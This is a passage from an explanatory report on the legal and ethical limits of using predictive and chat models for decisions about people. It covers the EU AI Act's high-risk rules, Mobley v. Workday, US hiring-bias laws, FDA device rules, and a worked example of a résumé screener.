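Organisations that write a scope statement assume that some version of the use is acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations should presume the opposite for a large class of systems. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. One example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

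The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and other documents, found 47 such systems in use and examined eight of the most consequential. They checked these eight against seven criticisms from earlier research and concluded that the same flaws recur and are hard to fix with better technology. They argue that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

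One flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a landlord's model correctly predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent. The prediction doesn't show whether a payment plan would keep them up to date, so the landlord can't use it to decide whether to offer one or refuse the tenancy. Another flaw is that the recorded outcome may differ from what matters, as it did when an algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions also takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made the system attractive. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that predictive optimization fails on its own terms, whether or not automated decisions are wrong in principle.

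A general chat model that ranks job applicants fits their definition only loosely, because nobody trained it to predict how well people would do the job. That makes justification more important, since the developer of a predictive tool has at least compared its output with some recorded outcome, while someone who writes a prompt may not have checked the model's output against any outcome.

The main objection to such limits is that people's decisions may be worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites research comparing statistical and human judgment that goes back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. It also cites a review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 56 years of studies, which found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians. People are biased too, as the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan showed.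 Mullainathan has also argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The care-management score supports this, since changing its label greatly reduced its racial bias, and a training course for thousands of doctors could not be expected to do the same.

This reply is right that refusing a model has a downside, because the existing process continues. But it justifies using a particular model only if someone has compared that model with the people it would replace or advise, on the same decision. The statistical formulas in those studies were mostly simple rules fitted to known outcomes, so their success is weak evidence that an untested prompt will work. The people may also be fairer than expected. Without advice, participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues chose White and other candidates about equally for well-paid jobs, though volunteers in a study may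 take more care than tired recruiters. Employers that share a model may also all reject the same person for the same bad reason, whereas different recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one can try another.

Refusing to use a model is better when nobody will be able to find out whether the decisions were right, or when the decision shouldn't depend on a prediction. The humanities grants had both problems. Refusing is also better when the organisation can't afford reviewers with enough time and authority to disagree with the model.

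A lottery is another alternative to a model, besides unaided human judgment. An employer with 400 applicants and time for 20 interviews could remove those without a required licence and draw lots among the rest. A lottery won't find the best candidates, but it gives equally qualified people the same chance, costs almost nothing and is easy to explain to those who lose. The employer can also use it to test a model. If the model's top 20 contain no more good candidates than 20 drawn at random, the employer has no reason to use the model.

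## Legal duties when a model is put to a new purpose

An organisation can drop its own limits on a model when they become inconvenient, but it must still follow the law. The hard legal question with a repurposed model is who is responsible, because the developer built the model for general use and the customer chose which decision to use it for.

### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases most duties on what a system is for. It classes systems for certain uses as "high-risk", which means they are legal but must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, has the heaviest duties. A deployer, such as an employer that uses the system at work, has fewer.

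Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chat system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough. For example, the exclusion fails if the terms forbid hiring decisions but the website shows a recruiter ranking applicants with the product.

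Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies allow their models to be used for employment decisions with human review, instead of excluding that use. If the final guidelines keep the draft's approach, chat products sold on those terms could themselves be high-risk. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

### The high-risk list

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The employment entry covers targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* sets out. It also covers decisions on promotion and dismissal. The entry on essential services covers eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and patient triage.

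Many consequential decisions are not on the list of high-risk uses. If a European ministry used a chat model to cancel humanities grants, as DOGE did, the system would probably not count as high-risk, because the list's entry on benefits concerns essential assistance to individuals.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what the system is for, and it treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from the high-risk classification. A provider can claim an exception for a system that only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, checks past decisions for patterns or prepares for a later assessment. None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to perform at work. The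 Commission gives software that screens CVs for apprenticeships as an example of a system that doesn't qualify for any exception.

Under the draft guidelines, modules are assessed together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so a company can't avoid its legal duties by splitting a screener into one module that extracts skills and another that scores them.

### The separate route for medical devices

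An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Whether the software counts as a device again depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

A triage model can fall under both routes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider of such a system to follow the device procedure, which includes checking the AI Act's requirements. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where device law and other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

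### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 25*), a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises companies to work out in advance which changes would trigger new obligations.

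The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The July amendment specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by fines, which under the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An original provider, however, owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores the ban takes on all the duties but has no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This discourages misuse, but it also means that the least careful customers will know the least about the model.

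Under a separate rule, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. Open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open licence. It isn't obvious how an employer that downloads a free model will get the model's developer to sign such an agreement.

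### What applies in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them, including Article 25 and the duties of deployers.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, including emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
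| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with later dates for older models |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, benefits and triage | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices and other regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

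One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that introduces a screening system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design of their systems hasn't changed.

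The July amendment also lets deployers, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias. Previously the act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

Older laws apply in the meantime. EU equality law forbids discrimination in hiring whether or not a computer is involved. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's score for a job applicant may be such a decision if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

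### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in hiring, so applicants rely on discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, and proving it generally requires evidence of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a group. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, the employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

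Disparate impact is easier to apply to software than disparate treatment because nobody has to prove that a model or its maker intended to discriminate, but it depends on group totals. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the effects of names on GPT-oss-120b's decisions nearly cancelled out, so a disparate-impact claim over race would probably fail. A rejected applicant might argue disparate treatment instead, but it is unsettled whose intent would count.

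An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order did not change the statutes, and applicants can still sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case is a private lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He and three other applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies this, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

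The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and what evidence the parties must share.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent |
| May 2025 | She provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action |
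| Early 2026 | She held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law |
| May 2026 | Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data |
| June 2026 | Lin let claims under California law and an amended disability claim proceed, and removed two other additions |
| July 2026 | A report said Lin had refused Workday permission to appeal the age ruling immediately |

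The age ruling is vulnerable on a later appeal. HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals courts that had reached the opposite conclusion. Lin refused an immediate appeal on the ground that it would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The June ruling matters most to companies that sell screening tools. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that Workday wanted its liability under California law to depend on its customers' liability. Lin rejected this because California's Supreme Court had held in 2023 that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities. She also held that the law can apply to screening done from Workday's California headquarters, even when the applicant lives elsewhere.

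In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that hiring tools can infer illness from signs that redaction misses, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of it. Lin allowed them to add this allegation without ruling on the evidence. Also without ruling on the evidence, she removed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's screening of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.

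The May ruling makes such evidence harder to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's test data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. A vendor that tests its product for bias this way can withhold the findings from the people suing it.

### City and state rules

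New York City, California and Illinois have taken different approaches, and Colorado has passed and then postponed the broadest act of the four.

| Place | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent bias audit within the year before use, published summary, notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, civil rights rules | No discrimination through automated systems, including by disparate impact; records kept for four years | October 2025 |
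| California, privacy rules | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | January 2027 for existing uses |
| Illinois | No use of AI with a discriminatory effect, no postcodes as a proxy for race, notice to applicants and staff | January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments, reasons for refusals, a chance to appeal | Postponed from February to 30 June 2026 |

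Colorado's legislature delayed the act to reconsider it in the 2026 session. Employers there should check which version is in force before relying on the 2024 text.

New York's audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might be able to use the figure in a lawsuit. For systems that give scores, the audit measures the share of each group scoring above the median, so it can miss a low ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

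California's civil rights rules don't require an audit, but they give employers a reason to test properly, because courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. The rules also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, much as Judge Lin did with Workday.

### Intended use under US medical-device rules

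The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices in the United States, also starts from intended use. It infers this from labels, advertising, design and the circumstances of sale. Under its regulations since 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use a product for another purpose is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. A general chat model therefore doesn't become a medical device just because doctors ask it about patients, but a company that sells the same model for detecting sepsis has given it a medical use. The EU's draft guidelines are stricter about general products, because broad marketing and a foreseeable use can be enough.

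Federal law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

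The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The fourth condition is difficult for chat models to meet. They can always produce an explanation, but it may not reveal what drove the recommendation, as in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks. When a decision is urgent, the professional may also have no time to check, so a product sold for emergency triage will usually be a device. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

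The FDA's medical device rules apply mainly to manufacturers, and the agency doesn't generally regulate how doctors practise. A doctor who consults a chat model on her own initiative may not break any of these rules. But a separate 2024 federal health rule requires her hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

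### A résumé screener built on a chat model

Suppose a retailer with shops in France and California builds its own résumé screener in December 2026. Its software sends each application to a general chat model through the developer's interface and gets back a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters read the 50 highest-scoring applications out of every 400. The developer's terms allow the model to be used for hiring with human review.

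In France, the retailer would be the provider even without Article 25, because it developed a new system for hiring and put it into service under its own name. If it had only told recruiters to paste résumés into an ordinary chat product, Article 25 would make it the provider if that product clearly excluded hiring. A product marketed for any purpose might already be high-risk under the draft guidelines, in which case the retailer would be a deployer.

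| | Retailer | Developer of the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| France, now | Obey equality and data-protection law, including by telling applicants how it uses their data | Give companies that build on the model documentation about its abilities and limits |
| France, once high-risk duties apply | As provider: manage risks, test accuracy and bias, document the system, assess its conformity and register it. As deployer: assign competent reviewers, monitor results, keep logs for at least six months and inform applicants | Agree in writing on information and technical access |
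| California | Avoid disparate treatment and impact, and keep records for four years. From January 2027, check whether the privacy rules apply | Probably nothing specific to hiring, unless it counts as the retailer's agent |

The deployer's duties in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which also requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

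Because the retailer starts before 2 December 2027, its French system is exempt from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. If the developer retires the model in 2028, the retailer will have to switch to another, which may score applicants differently. Regulators may treat that switch as a significant change, which would end the exemption.

The main legal problem in California is the 350 applicants nobody reads about. If the retailer argues that people make the decisions, it will have to explain who decided to reject those applicants. The developer's position is less certain. Workday allegedly designed and ran tools for screening applicants, whereas this developer only answers requests from the retailer's software. The rulings in Mobley don't settle whether answering those requests makes the developer an agent.

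### Compliance and enforcement

New York City has the longest compliance record, and it is poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

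The city relied mostly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

US federal enforcement has been rare. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The claim concerned an explicit age rule, which is much easier to prove than an inherited association. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun, so nobody can measure compliance with them.

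### Too broad or too easily avoided

Companies object that the EU rules cover too much. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. A small firm that uses a chat model to sort 30 applications could face documentation duties designed for software companies. The act allows simpler paperwork for smaller firms, and most hiring software needs no outside assessment, but a ten-person firm still can't run a meaningful bias audit on 30 applicants. It would make more sense for the vendor to do the testing, but the rules make that harder when they treat the customer as the provider.

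One objection to the rules is that companies can avoid them by understating what their tools do. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you’re hired, fired, promoted* advises that general tools for tasks such as summarising meetings and drafting job advertisements usually aren't high-risk, even when staff use them around decisions about hiring or dismissal. That seems right for drafting an advertisement, but less convincing for summarising an interview, because the summary can influence the hiring decision.

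In the EU, a provider that claims an exception must document its reasons and register the system, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. New York's law has no equivalent, so an employer that decides its tool is out of scope doesn't have to tell anyone. If employers had to register that decision with a one-sentence explanation, they would have little extra work and inspectors would have a list to check.
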